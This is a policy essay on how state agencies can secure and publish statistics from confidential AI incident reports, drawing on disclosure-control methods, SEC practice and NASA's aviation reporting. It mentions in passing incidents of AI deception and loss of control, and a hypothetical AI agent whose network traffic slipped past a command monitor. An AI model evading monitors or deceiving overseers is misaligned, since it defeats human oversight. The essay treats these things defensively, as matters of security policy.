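CISA said at the end of November that it had responded to "numerous" intrusions involving AI hacking tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies, but it would not say how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). One of the tools is Artex, a Chinese-made platform that can use any large language model to automate several stages of a break-in. Officials have tied it to breaches at the CIA and the FBI (Constantin, 2026,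 *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even though the tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

Guru told the California legislators that, according to the security firm Mandiant, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks on it fell from roughly two months in 2018 to five days in 2023. Attackers now often start before a fix exists. She said AI will accelerate this trend, though it did not start it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review.

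AI helps defenders too. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks testified that the company had used a frontier model to scan 130 of its products, doing about three years of work in three weeks and finding 26 flaws. He said AI had cut its customers' average incident response time from two or three days to less than ten minutes. Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks both sell tools to defenders, so they have an interest in saying this, but both also described difficulties. Guru said that fixing flaws was now harder than finding them, because repairs to old systems take a long time and usually mean shutting them down. McClellan had met state officials who could not keep up with the serious flaws they already knew about.

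When an agency can't repair a flaw quickly, it can sometimes use what McClellan called virtual patching. The flaw stays in the software, but a firewall detects and blocks attempts to exploit it.

Because attacks can now be built faster, an incident report is especially dangerous if stolen in its first weeks. In the invented gateway case, eight weeks pass before the last known customer installs the repair. A thief who stole the description of the flaw on the first day might have needed most of that time to build an attack in 2018, but might need only hours with current AI. The agency should protect the description most strongly until the repairs are finished, and can relax that protection afterwards.

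Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the hearing that AI makes it much easier to collect scattered public facts about a power or water system and turn them into a plan of attack. A thief could combine dull-looking entries from a stolen AI record with public information in the same way, so the agency can't safely leave the lower-graded fields unprotected.

### Safeguards, from the network to the breach notice

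The first safeguard is to keep the records on a separate network. In November hackers exposed information from the CIA and at least two other spy agencies by breaking into an unclassified system for open-source intelligence. Officials said classified material was not at risk, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). An agency can't disconnect the portal where developers file reports, but it can move each one to an isolated network within hours and erase the portal's copy.

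Officials will probably want to use AI to search the reports. If they sent Anthropic's incident reports to an OpenAI model, they would give a rival a copy. Gleason said that open-weight models let his laboratory use AI on isolated networks that the data never leaves. But most of the leading open models are Chinese and might contain backdoors.

Encryption makes a stolen file unreadable without the key, so the agency has to keep the keys somewhere a thief can't reach, as CISA did. It should also use a different key for each developer's file, so that one stolen key opens only one file. Encryption does little against someone who logs in as an authorised official, because the system decrypts the file for them.

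A hardware token addresses that weakness by requiring the official to insert a card or touch a small device as well as enter a password. With tokens in place, the contractor's stolen password would not have been enough to get into OPM's systems. Tokens would not have stopped Ieremenko, who bypassed the login.

The agency therefore also needs monitoring to spot intruders who get past its other defences. CISA noticed its intruder within about three days, while OPM's second intruder went unnoticed for nearly a year. An automatic rule could freeze any account that opened an unusual number of files, before anyone read the access log. It would sometimes lock out an official who had a good reason to open them, but this is tolerable because few people need the records every day.

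Deletion dates limit how much a thief can take. The chemical programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023, but six months later CISA still held personal information that plants had submitted as far back as 2015. SB 53 sets no date for deleting incident reports. An agency could set a date for each field in a report. For example, it could erase the description of a flaw once everyone had repaired it and the agency had checked its annual totals.

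The last safeguard is to tell developers promptly when their records are stolen. A developer that learns of the theft the same day can replace a monitor before the thief works out how to evade it, but five months later it may be too late. California's general breach law requires state agencies to notify people whose unencrypted personal information has been stolen, but a description of a company's monitor is not personal information, and SB 53 does not require notice of such a theft either. The office could promise in its own procedures to notify developers within, say, 24 hours.

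### Controlled and classified information

The US government calls sensitive records that are not secret enough to classify "controlled unclassified information". Its rules for them date from a 2010 executive order and a 2016 regulation. Officials must mark the records, keep them behind at least one physical barrier, and destroy them so that nobody can reconstruct them. Federal computer systems that hold them need at least "moderate" protection, the same level that the 2022 cyber law requires for incident reports. Contractors' systems must generally meet a separate NIST standard, which covers multi-factor authentication, logs, encryption and incident response.

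These rules would be a sensible minimum for AI records, but they have limits. They allow access for any "lawful government purpose", a looser standard than "need to know". The label doesn't exempt a record from the Freedom of Information Act. The rules also don't bind a state office unless it agrees to follow them, usually as a condition of receiving federal information. They don't guarantee safety either, since the chemical plants' security plans were already in a protected category of this kind.

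Classification adds much stronger protection. Readers need a security clearance, and officials must keep the records in approved safes or rooms and on separate networks with encryption approved by the National Security Agency. But secure rooms are expensive, clearances can take months, and people can't read the records at their desks or discuss them on an ordinary phone.

The larger drawback of classification is that fewer people can act on the information. The engineers at the company that makes the gateway may lack clearances, and the security staff at the two other developers that use it may also lack them. If officials classified the whole incident report, they would have to produce an unclassified warning before anyone could repair the flaw. It would make more sense to classify only the most dangerous parts, such as detailed results from a test of a model's hacking ability, and handle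 the rest as controlled information.

### The arithmetic of copies

Every safeguard has to work wherever a copy is held. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding a record has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and that a breach at one makes a breach at another no more or less likely. With five holders, the chance that none has a breach that year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 9.6%.

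| Number of holders | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

Under these assumptions, keeping one copy for five years is as risky as giving copies to five holders for one year. Setting a deletion date can therefore reduce the risk of theft as much as refusing to share the records.

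In practice, the risks to different holders are not independent. Holders often buy the same software, so one new flaw in a remote-access device can expose all of them in the same week. They may share a contractor, as many agencies do, or one holder's files may contain passwords for another's. Attackers who find a working method will usually try it on similar targets.

If each of the five holders really has a 2% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is at most 10%, however their risks are related, so 9.6% can be only slightly too low. If all five used the same vulnerable system and always failed together, the chance would be only 2%, but one attack would then expose everything they held, including records they had not shared with each other.

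The bigger problem is that every holder's 2% risk can rise at once. If a new AI hacking tool raised each holder's risk to 6% in one year, the chance of at least one breach among five would be about 27%, even if the holders had nothing else in common. Risk will also differ between holders. Four careful agencies at 2% and one small office at 10% have a combined risk of about 17%, most of it from the small office. Before sending a report to another body, an official should worry more about the recipient with the weakest security than about the number of recipients.

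### Checking a document without keeping it

An agency can avoid some of these risks by leaving sensitive documents with the developer. In an on-site inspection, officials go to the developer's premises, read the files, question the staff and perhaps watch a test. The government then has only the inspectors' notes to protect. But the inspectors see only what the developer shows them, and may not be able to return to a document if they have questions later. They also can't easily compare two developers' files, which is how an agency would notice that both had the same flaw. And the documents still aren't safe if the developer's own security is poor.

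A secure reading room would let officials compare documents from several developers. The developers could place their documents in a room run by the agency or a neutral body, where officials could read them on computers with no outside connection and no means of copying. Lawyers in American patent cases often examine a rival company's source code this way. The room is still a central store, but a thief would have to get into the building. The agency loses speed, because an official who has to book a visit can't use the document at midnight during an emergency. A reader can also still remember a training method and write it down at home.

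The agency can hold even less by keeping only a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common one). Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown long file from its string, or to produce a different file with the same string.

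In the gateway case, this would work as follows:

1. On 5 March the developer calculates the hash of its complete logs and sends the string to the agency with its report. It keeps the logs.
2. The agency records the string and the date.
3. A year later someone questions whether the agent really copied only 1,200 customer records. The agency asks for the logs and calculates the hash again.
4. If the two strings match, nobody has altered the logs since 5 March. If they differ, the developer has to explain why.

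A thief who stole the hash of the logs would learn nothing useful about them. Short documents need more protection because a thief can guess their contents. If a developer lodged the hash of a compute figure rounded to two significant figures, there would be only 90 possibilities between 10^26 and 10^27, and a laptop could try them all instantly. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it and keep that string secret until the check.

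Hashes could also ease the conflict between deletion and later verification. An agency could compute the hash of an incident report, delete the report on schedule and keep the hash. An auditor who doubted an old total could then ask the developer for its copy and use the hash to confirm that it matches the report originally filed. This works only if the developer has to keep its copy for long enough and produce it on request.

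A more basic limit is that a hash proves a document has not changed since the developer lodged it, but not that the document was true. A developer could falsify its logs on 4 March and lodge a valid hash the next day, or lodge hashes of two versions and later produce the more convenient one. The agency can prevent the second of these by accepting only one labelled hash for each document. To catch the false log, it would need other evidence, such as the gateway maker's own records of the traffic. The agency also can't learn what the logs contain until someone opens them, so to warn the other two developers it still has to hold the name of the gateway and a description of the flaw.

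## Publishing totals when only a few companies report

An agency can protect its records from theft and still reveal some of what they contain in its public summary. The three states' annual summaries will leave out names and combine the incidents into totals, but if only about five developers report, those two steps don't hide much.

Suppose a summary gives a total of nine incidents. Readers know roughly which five companies could have reported them, and in New York they will be able to look up which large developers have filed a disclosure statement. Four companies have already announced all their incidents, eight in total. Readers can therefore work out that the ninth belongs to the fifth company, the only one relying on the state to keep its incident confidential.

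*Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity disclosure, where a reader can tell whose record they are looking at, from attribute disclosure, where a reader learns a fact about a particular company. Removing names mainly prevents identity disclosure. In this example, everyone learns that the fifth company had an incident without seeing its report. A total of eight would have shown that it reported none, and a total of zero would have shown that every company's count was zero.

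Hundepool and colleagues also explain that an agency should care because a company that realises a rival can work out its figures may refuse to answer next time or, if the law makes it answer, give inaccurate data.

### Rules for withholding a total

Statistics offices have long dealt with this problem, because a region may have only one mining company. Their methods, called disclosure control, start with rules for deciding which totals are unsafe to publish.

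Suppose five developers tell an agency that they used 60, 25, 3, 1 and 1 units of training compute last year. In the formulas below, X is the total (here 90), x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ is the next largest, and so on.

| Rule | Withhold the total if | Applied to the total of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contributors | Fewer than m companies contributed, usually with m = 3 | Five companies contributed: publish |
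| Dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X | With n = 1 and k = 90, 60 is less than 81: publish |
| p% rule | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ | With p = 10, 5 is less than 6: withhold |

The usual minimum number of companies behind a published total is three, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie) reports that some offices treat their minimum as a hard limit and others as a starting point for discussion. An AI agency would need the second approach, because five companies of very different sizes are much easier to tell apart than five similar ones.

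The dominance rule deals with unequal sizes by withholding a total that comes mostly from one or a few companies. The result depends heavily on k, the percentage of the total above which those companies' combined share is considered too large. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology*, a 1994 guide to US agencies' practices that was updated in 2005, describes in its first edition a rule at the Department of Agriculture's research service. No respondent could make up 60% or more of a published total without giving written permission. The research service would have withheld the total of 90, since the largest developer accounts for 67% of it.

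Under the p% rule, the agency tests how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest one's figure. In the example, the second company subtracts its own 25 units from the total of 90 and learns that the largest used at most 65. The largest used 60, so this estimate is 8.3% too high, which is within the 10% margin. The estimate is off by the 5 units that the three small companies used, so the agency compares those 5 units with 10% of 60, or 6 units. The largest company can do the same calculation, but it learns only that the second used at most 30 units, which is 20% too high. If the small companies had used 7 units between them, the agency could have published the total.

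Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule to dominance, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gave federal agencies the same advice in 1994. A dominance rule that covers only the largest company can miss the risk from a close rival. In one of the handbook's examples, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The total easily passes a 90% rule, but the second company can estimate the largest contribution to within 2%. An office can avoid this by testing the two largest together, but it will then withhold more than it needs to. If the two largest developers used 50 and 40 units and the rest used 6 in total, the second company's estimate of the largest would be 56, which is 12% too high, so the total would pass the p% rule with p = 10. An office using the matching two-company dominance rule, which has a limit of 90.9%, would withhold the total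 because the two companies account for 94% of it.

AI companies may know more about their rivals than these rules assume, because outside researchers publish estimates of training compute. Under an extension called the (p,q) rule, the agency assumes that the second company can already estimate the smaller contributions to within q%, and it withholds the total if the remainder is less than (p/q) × x₁. With p = 10 and q = 50, the limit in the compute example rises from 6 to 12.

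Both guides tell agencies to keep the value of p secret. If a reader could work out from the rest of a table that a company's withheld figure is at most 66, and knew that the agency always leaves a margin of exactly 10%, the reader could divide 66 by 1.1 to get the actual figure, 60. But an office could also call an embarrassing total unsafe, and readers who don't know p couldn't check the calculation. The office should at least give p to its auditor in confidence.

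The usual forms of these rules would not have stopped the agency from publishing the nine incidents. Suppose the four open companies announced 3, 2, 2 and 1 incidents and the fifth company had 1. The total has five contributors, the largest accounts for a third of it, and the three smallest together account for 4 incidents, far above 10% of the largest company's 3. Statisticians designed the usual rules for a reader who knows one company's figure, but here every reader knows four.

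Where companies might pool their figures, Hundepool and colleagues say the minimum number of contributors should be two more than the number of figures that someone could pool. With four figures already public, the agency would need six contributors, and it has five. Hundepool and colleagues generally advise against high minimums, because an office seldom knows how many figures outsiders can put together. For example, 99 of the 100 contributors to a total might be listed companies that publish their own numbers. A state AI office is in a better position because it can look up what the developers have announced, and it should do so just before it publishes anything.

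### How readers can recover a withheld figure

If an office withholds one entry in a table but publishes the total, readers can often work out the missing entry. Suppose the nine incidents were six losses of control, two deceptions and one theft of model weights, and the office withholds the theft because only one company was involved. A reader can calculate 9 − 6 − 2 = 1. The office therefore has to withhold a second entry, which is called complementary suppression. If it also withholds the deceptions, the reader knows only that the two entries add up to three.

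A table with both row and column totals gives the reader more to work with. Here is a different set of nine incidents.

| | Loss of control | Deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | withheld | withheld | 6 |
| July to December | withheld | withheld | 3 |
| Whole year | 5 | 4 | 9 |

There were five losses of control in the whole year, so at most five happened from January to June. At most three happened from July to December, so at least two happened earlier. The withheld entry is therefore between two and five. If the July to December total had been one and the January to June total eight, the withheld entry could only have been four or five. Statistics offices use software to find such ranges in bigger tables, and they withhold more entries if a range is too narrow.

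Companies in the table can infer more from it than the public can. Suppose one developer had both deceptions in the first example and another had the theft. The public knows only that the two withheld entries add up to three, but each developer can subtract its own number from three to find the other's. Complementary suppression would therefore hide each developer's figure from everyone except the other developer, its closest rival.

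Tables from two agencies can also undo each other's protection. If California and New York both receive the same nine reports but withhold different entries, a reader could use each state's table to fill in entries missing from the other.

| | California's table | New York's table |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | withheld | 6 |
| Deception | 2 | withheld |
| Theft of weights | withheld | withheld |
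| Total | 9 | 9 |

A reader can work out from California's table alone that losses of control and thefts total seven, and from New York's alone that deceptions and thefts total three. A reader with both tables can subtract the two deceptions and six losses of control from the overall total of nine and find that there was one theft. The two offices can prevent this only by agreeing on which entries to withhold before either of them publishes. Their reports on 2027 are both due on 1 January 2028.

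Corrections to published totals can reveal confidential information in the same way. California lets a developer amend an incident report. If the office then changed an old total from nine to ten, a reader who had kept the earlier version would see the change and might be able to match it to a company's own announcement.

### The SEC's statistics on private funds

Finance has the best working example of public totals drawn from confidential filings. Registered advisers that manage at least $150 million in private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, must file a confidential form called Form PF with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form covers the funds' assets, borrowing and investments.

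The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) describes how the agency handles the filings. Only authorised experts can open the database, and they may share data only with colleagues who need it for their work. A committee of senior staff oversees access and security, and staff review every figure before release. The agency has published quarterly statistics since October 2015, and they now fill more than 140 tables. SEC staff also use the filings to help choose which firms to examine and investigate, so advisers are not protected by the kind of limit on use that Congress set for cyberattack reports.

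The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 covers 54,039 funds and 3,999 advisers. SEC staff write in the introduction that the figures are "aggregated, rounded, and/or masked", and they mark masked figures with three asterisks.

One table counts funds whose advisers also run a separate account with much the same investments. The staff masked the counts for two of its seven fund types, liquidity funds (which resemble money market funds) and securitized asset funds. The other five counts add up to 1,555 and the published total is 1,567, so the two masked counts must add up to 12, but a reader can't tell how to divide the 12 between them. If the staff had masked only one count, a reader could have found it by subtraction, so at least one of the masks may be a complementary suppression.

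The masking in a second table is easier to undo. The table shows what large liquidity funds held each month, and in March 2024 the staff masked both municipal debt and a category of short-term loans. The visible holdings add up to $310 billion. Elsewhere in the same edition, the staff give these funds' net assets for that quarter as $327 billion, which leaves about $17 billion for the two masked categories. The two totals measure slightly different things, but the estimate is good. In April the staff published both categories, which added up to $16.4 billion, nearly all of it in the loans. The estimate does not reveal any single fund's holdings, because dozens of funds contributed to the table, but it shows that masking hides little when a related total is public and the same categories are published a month later.

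The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, publishes charts based on the same filings as the SEC in its *Hedge Fund Monitor*. It keeps its rounding and masking consistent with the SEC's so that readers can't use one publication to fill gaps in the other. California and New York could make a similar arrangement.

Some of the SEC's other methods would work badly for AI. The agency publishes the median size of about 2,000 large hedge funds, which reveals almost nothing about any one of them. With only five developers, the median would be one developer's exact figure, 3 units in the compute example. Publishing the average would not help either, because a reader could multiply it by five to get the total.

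The SEC has to mask some figures even though its smallest group of filers, the advisers to large liquidity funds, had 21 members in early 2025. *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposes raising the threshold for filing Form PF from $150 million to $1 billion, which would shrink such groups. Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) reports the agencies' estimate that this would release almost half of the advisers from filing but still cover about 94% of the assets. That is a sensible trade for a regulator looking for financial risk. State legislators made a similar trade when they limited their laws to developers of the largest AI models, which left too few companies for a total to conceal any one company's figures.

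### Federal AI uses missing from the public list

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop notes that the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, says the Defense Department is exempt from some of the inventory rules.

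In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tried to fill this gap with totals. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to submit metrics on the AI uses that they did not have to list individually. But BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that it was unclear when the government would publish these metrics. The main duties in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) are the inventory itself, combined entries for common commercial tools, and information about waivers. They do not include metrics on unlisted uses.

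This is a pity, because these totals would be much safer to publish than a count of AI incidents. A total for the Defense Department would fail the minimum-contributors rule because it has only one contributor. But the department's use of AI is not a secret. Only the individual uses are, and a figure such as 800 would not reveal any of them. An agency therefore has to decide what it is protecting before it picks a rule.

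News reports disagree even about how much the public total grew. Government Executive says the number of uses grew by 105% from 1,757 in 2024, while FedScoop puts the growth at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 figure of about 2,100. They presumably used different versions of the 2024 list. Readers can check the published lists to resolve the discrepancy, but if the total came from confidential records, they would have to rely on the agency to explain it.

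### Adding random noise

Under differential privacy, an agency deliberately publishes a slightly inaccurate total. It adds a random number to the true total and sets the size of the randomness to limit how much any one contributor's data can affect what readers see.

The definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one person's or company's data. Let M be the process that turns records into a published figure. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

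P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. At ε = 1, changing the protected data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

Agencies usually protect a count by adding Laplace noise, which is most likely to be near zero and rapidly becomes less likely further away. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the protected data could change the count. The agency therefore has to decide whether to hide one incident or everything a company reported. With a true total of nine and ε = 1, hiding one incident gives a standard deviation of about 1.4, while hiding a company's whole report could give one larger than the total.

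| What the noise hides | Δ | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 1.4 | 6 to 12 |
| All the incidents of a company that may have up to ten | 10 | 14 | −21 to 39 |

The smaller noise leaves a usable figure. A reader who knows about the eight announced incidents, and thinks it equally likely that the fifth company had none or one, can be at most 73% sure either way after seeing the published figure. But this noise gives much less protection to a company with many incidents. If the reader is trying to tell whether the fifth company had none or five, the factor of 2.7 applies five times and becomes about 148.

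The larger noise would hide the company's whole record, but its standard deviation is greater than the count itself. About one published figure in five would be negative. The agency could replace negative numbers with zero, but the figure would still be useless to legislators. Raising ε to 5 would reduce the standard deviation to 2.8 but make the protection as weak as in the case of the five incidents.

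Differential privacy works much better with large groups. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and an error of 14 hardly matters in a town of 9,000 people. When only five companies report, the agency has to add enough noise to hide any one of them, which is a fifth of the contributors.

A reader can average several noisy versions of the same total, so two independent releases at ε = 1 protect the data only as well as one release at ε = 2. An agency that updated its figures every quarter would have to add more noise each time or accept weaker protection. The agency also needs a firm limit on how many incidents one company can contribute. If it counted Anthropic's 20 unfinished visa applications as 20 incidents, noise chosen for a limit of ten per company would be too small.

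### Adding figures without showing them to anyone

The methods so far assume that the agency has the companies' figures. With secret sharing, companies can find the sum of their figures without showing them to the agency or to each other.

Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 near-misses. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it once any hundreds are dropped from the sum. Each developer keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two developers.

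| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum without hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 31 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| B's number | 12 | 74 | 21 | 7 |
| C's number | 66 | 9 | 27 | 2 |
| Column sum without hundreds | 9 | 41 | 63 | 13 |

Each developer adds the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums are 9, 41 and 63, which add up to 113. Dropping the hundred leaves 13, the true total of 4, 7 and 2.

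A has seen one piece of B's number, which is 12. The other two pieces could add up to anything, so B's number could still be anything from 0 to 99. A also learns nothing from the column sums that it couldn't learn from the total.

But the total can still reveal individual companies' figures. A subtracts its own four from the total and learns that B and C had nine between them. If C has announced its two, A knows that B had seven. If A has announced its figure as well, everyone can work out B's. Secret sharing protects the inputs during the calculation, but it doesn't make the total any safer to publish. With a more elaborate version, the companies could apply the p% rule inside the calculation and reveal the total only if it passed.

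Nobody could check that B's figure of seven was honest, because only B has seen it. The state would also have no description of the incidents, so it could not warn other companies about a shared flaw. Secret sharing is therefore a poor replacement for mandatory incident reports. It would suit figures that companies do not have to give the state, such as counts of near-misses that fall short of the legal definition.

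### What an agency could publish instead

An agency that cannot safely publish "nine" still has several ways to publish something.

| Remedy | The nine incidents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wider bands | "6 to 10 incidents" | Hides moderate changes from year to year |
| Longer periods | One total for three years | The same few companies contribute |
| Delay | The exact total, two years later | Readers can still identify the company |
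| Pooling jurisdictions | One total for several governments | Overlapping reports and different definitions |
| Lessons in place of counts | A description of what failed, with no number | Nobody can tell how common the failure is |
| Consent | The exact total, if the fifth company agrees | The company can refuse |

A band of 6 to 10 works well here because readers who already know of eight incidents can conclude only that the fifth company had none, one or two. A band of 9 to 12 would prove that it had at least one. The agency should fix its bands before it sees the reports, because otherwise readers could try to guess why it chose those edges. The SEC uses bands for the number of funds an adviser runs, and the top band, 100 or more, contained 61 advisers in early 2025.

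A longer period mostly hides when an incident happened. It would let the agency break its figures down by type of failure, since each type would have more incidents, but it would not increase the number of developers beyond five unless new ones had joined over the three years. The states also have to report every year, so an office would have to publish a rough annual figure and a more detailed one every third year, and make sure that readers could not subtract one from the other.

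Delaying publication reduces the harm a figure can do but doesn't hide which company it came from. It helps more with security risks than with reputational damage or lawsuits. The SEC's statistics are already delayed. Crane Data quotes the edition for the third quarter of 2025, which reflects filings received up to 13 March 2026, more than five months after the quarter ended. That delay is tolerable for trends in hedge fund borrowing, but too long for a warning about a flaw that attackers can exploit in days.

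Pooling is useful only if it brings in different companies. California, New York and Illinois regulate almost the same developers, so a joint total would mostly count the same incidents three times. The offices would have to remove the duplicates by comparing confidential reports. The EU's lower threshold could bring in more companies, but its definition of an incident is also wider, so the agencies would first have to agree on a common category.

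The office could avoid the arithmetic by publishing lessons instead of totals. In the gateway case, it could report that a monitor checking an agent's commands had missed the agent's network traffic. Engineers elsewhere could look for the same weakness without knowing whether it had occurred once or four times. Legislators would find this less useful, since they could not tell whether incidents were becoming more common. As with the name of the gateway product, an official would also have to check that a lesson did not identify a single company.

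Consent is the only remedy that allows an exact and timely total. US farm statisticians use it to publish estimates that would reveal a producer's figures. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, every party at risk must agree, each can withdraw consent, and the agreements come up for renewal every five years. In the nine-incident example, four companies have already published their own counts, so only the fifth is at risk and its permission would be enough.

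Consent can also change the result of the p% rule. Hundepool and colleagues explain that the agency should then test the largest company that has *not* agreed. If the developer with 60 units of compute gives permission, the largest remaining company has 25 units, and 10% of that is 2.5. The small companies' 5 units exceed this threshold, so the agency can publish the total of 90 that it previously had to withhold.

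Statisticians who compile the EU's foreign trade figures apply special protection only to companies that have asked for it, because the standard rules would blank out a very large part of the tables. Hundepool and colleagues report that there were no serious complaints for a long time. An AI agency could ask each developer whether it wants this protection when it files a report. The agency should not reveal which developers asked for protection, since readers would probably assume they had something to hide.

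In its first summaries, a state office could publish a range for the number of incidents, the types of failure without numbers, and the lessons other developers can use. It could add the exact total if every company whose information it might reveal agreed. These summaries would give little detail, but they would be safer than a precise figure with the names removed.

Legislators could also reconsider whether they need to hide each company's incident count. A developer's training compute may be a valuable trade secret, but the number of dangerous incidents it had last year is not much use to a competitor or an attacker. Publishing that number would not obviously cause any of the four kinds of harm that California's office has to avoid. The main obstacle is the requirement that the information be "anonymized". Dropping that requirement for simple counts would make companies less willing to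 report borderline cases, but the office would no longer have to try to conceal a company's identity in a group of five.

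## What confidential reporting achieved in aviation and medical devices

American agencies were collecting confidential incident reports long before they took an interest in AI. Since 1976, pilots have told NASA about their mistakes and near-collisions, and NASA has published what happened without naming the people involved. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for about two decades let manufacturers of some medical devices report millions of injuries and malfunctions in files that doctors could not see.

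### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, reviews nine American industries for precedents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It also sets out seven choices that designers of any reporting system face. The last column below applies these choices to California's SB 53.

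| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Both: officials learn from reports, but the attorney general may also receive them |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others; government or private bodies | Developers and the public, to an emergency agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
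| How far the danger went | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with other public bodies and an annual summary |

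Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant for both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine has little reason to report voluntarily. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

In the industries studied, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. It can change how companies behave. Kesari (2023) found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some of these laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report those breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which left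 out the attack on Hugging Face, could similarly let companies avoid reporting.

Severe harm is rare, and near misses are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They conclude that mandatory reports alone may not provide enough to learn from, and that voluntary channels can collect near misses if the people who report them don't expect punishment. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits.

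A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Pesticide reports pass from local to state to national systems, and each level forwards the reports that matter beyond its own area. In American cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, so the results are hard to combine. AI reporting could end up the same way, because the state laws, the federal guidance and the EU's rules define an incident differently.

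Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting, so their study is better evidence of how successful systems work than of how often reporting systems succeed. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

### How a pilot's mistake becomes a public warning

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at TWA.

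The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a national system but realised that pilots would not trust one run by the agency that could punish them. It asked NASA, which has no power over airlines, to run it instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with most of its funding from the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
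2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days and look for urgent hazards.
3. The analysts choose some reports for fuller study. They may telephone the reporter to ask what happened and why.
4. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
5. Staff enter the fully analysed reports in a searchable public database and destroy the originals.
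6. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it, such as an airport or an FAA office. NASA cannot order anyone to make a change.

Once NASA has destroyed an original report, neither a thief nor an FAA investigator can get the reporter's name from it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management. But an auditor who later doubts a database entry cannot compare it with the original or question its author.

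Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The FAA can still act if it learns about a violation in another way, perhaps from radar. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
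- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they reported on time. The immunity covers only the penalty, so the FAA may still record a violation.

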